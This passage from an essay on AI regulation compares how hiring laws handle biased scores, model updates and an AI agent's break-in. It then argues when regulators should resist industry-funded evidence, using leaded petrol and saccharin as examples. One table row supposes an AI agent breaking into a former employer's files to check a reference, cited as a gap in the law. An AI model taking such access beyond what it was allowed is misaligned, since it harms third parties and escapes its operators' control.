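| Women get lower scores | The yearly audit may show it | Rejected applicants can request human review | Not covered |
| Older applicants get lower scores | The audit doesn't compare ages | Rejected applicants can request human review | Not covered |
| A model update changes the scores | Possibly untested until the next yearly audit | Rejected applicants can request human review | The developer may have to publish basic information about the update |
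| The agent breaks into a former employer's files to check a reference | Not covered | Not covered | The developer reports it only if it involves injury, catastrophe or certain kinds of deception |

The hiring laws overlap on the women's scores, so the employer has to send different notices at different times. This is inconvenient, but the gaps are more serious. Federal law prohibits age discrimination, but none of these three laws requires anyone to check for it. Dealing with the break-in falls mostly to the victim's lawyers.

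The update is a problem because the people who know about it aren't the people who test for bias. Legislators could fix this without merging the regimes by requiring developers to tell customers about significant changes, and employers to test the agent again afterwards. The EU's AI Act already requires developers of general-purpose models to give technical information to companies that build on them. *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space* (Freeman and Rossi, 2012) treats coordination problems as inevitable when Congress gives related tasks to several agencies, but such agencies can consult one another, sign agreements or write rules jointly.

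Coordination is harder across borders. An audit in New York uses records of applicants' race, which EU privacy law lets companies process only in limited circumstances. *Who Governs the Machine* (2026), a paper about rules on the identities of AI systems, finds that no higher body can resolve such conflicts for a company.

A general duty of reasonable care could cover all four failures, including the break-in. But three companies were involved, and each could argue that another should have prevented it. Chesterman prefers a mixture of broad and narrow law. He thinks existing human rights and product liability law can deal with bias and ordinary safety problems if courts apply it to AI, but that the law still lacks red lines for AI that people can't control or contain.

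### When resistance protects a correct theory

Firms and governments can also use a regime's openness to revision to weaken rules they dislike, usually by citing new evidence. A regulator that ignores them may be right to do so, even if it looks resistant to evidence.

Suppose a regulator is 80 per cent confident in its theory when an industry group presents a study against it. Because the group has money at stake, it would produce such a study 40 per cent of the time even if the theory were right, and 60 per cent of the time if it were wrong. The regulator's confidence should fall only to about 73 per cent (0.32 / 0.44). If the study instead came from researchers with no stake, who would get the same result 60 per cent of the time if the theory were wrong but only 5 per cent if it were right, the regulator's confidence should fall to 25 per cent (0.04 / 0.16).

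Leaded petrol shows how much a regulator can achieve by holding firm. In 1982 the US Environmental Protection Agency considered relaxing its limits on lead, under pressure from refiners and a White House task force. But national blood tests showed that Americans' average lead levels had fallen about 37 per cent between 1976 and 1980, closely following the decline in leaded petrol. The agency tightened the limits instead, and in 1985 it ordered a further cut of about 90 per cent.

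Saccharin shows the opposite risk. In 1958 Congress banned any food additive found to cause cancer in animals, which left officials almost no discretion for lobbyists to exploit. In 1977 the Food and Drug Administration proposed banning saccharin because it caused bladder tumours in rats. Congress suspended the ban after a public outcry. Researchers later concluded that the tumours came from a process specific to rats, so the public had been right to oppose the ban, although the evidence was not yet available.

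The two mistakes would not have been equally harmful, because lead permanently damages children's brains, while a needless ban on saccharin would mainly have inconvenienced people who avoid sugar. Keeping a narrow theory slightly too long makes more sense when the harm is severe and irreversible and the evidence for its cause is strong, provided someone else is watching for other hazards.

Observers can check several things to tell whether evidence or pressure is behind a revision:

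- Did the evidence come before the proposal? The discoveries in Iraq preceded the reform of nuclear safeguards. A ministry that announces a change and then commissions a study to support it deserves more suspicion.
- Does the change fit the finding? Evidence that small models can be dangerous is a reason to add a test for them, but New York removed the one it had for distilled models.
- Would the regulator tighten a rule on evidence as strong as it now accepts for loosening one?
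- Has anyone without a stake reproduced the result, using data that critics can inspect?
- Will officials keep measuring the hazard? Colorado repealed the impact assessments that might have shown whether its repeal was a mistake.

These signs apply to stricter rules too, since a frightened public can push a regulator to focus on the wrong danger, as happened to FEMA after 2001. The signs can't show whether a rule is worth its cost, but voters can better judge whether that is a good reason to repeal it if legislators don't claim that the danger has gone away.

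A law could also require officials to keep measuring a hazard for, say, three years after they relax a rule against it. Companies would be free of the rule at once but would still have to supply data. They would probably object to the cost, but without the data nobody could check whether they had been right.
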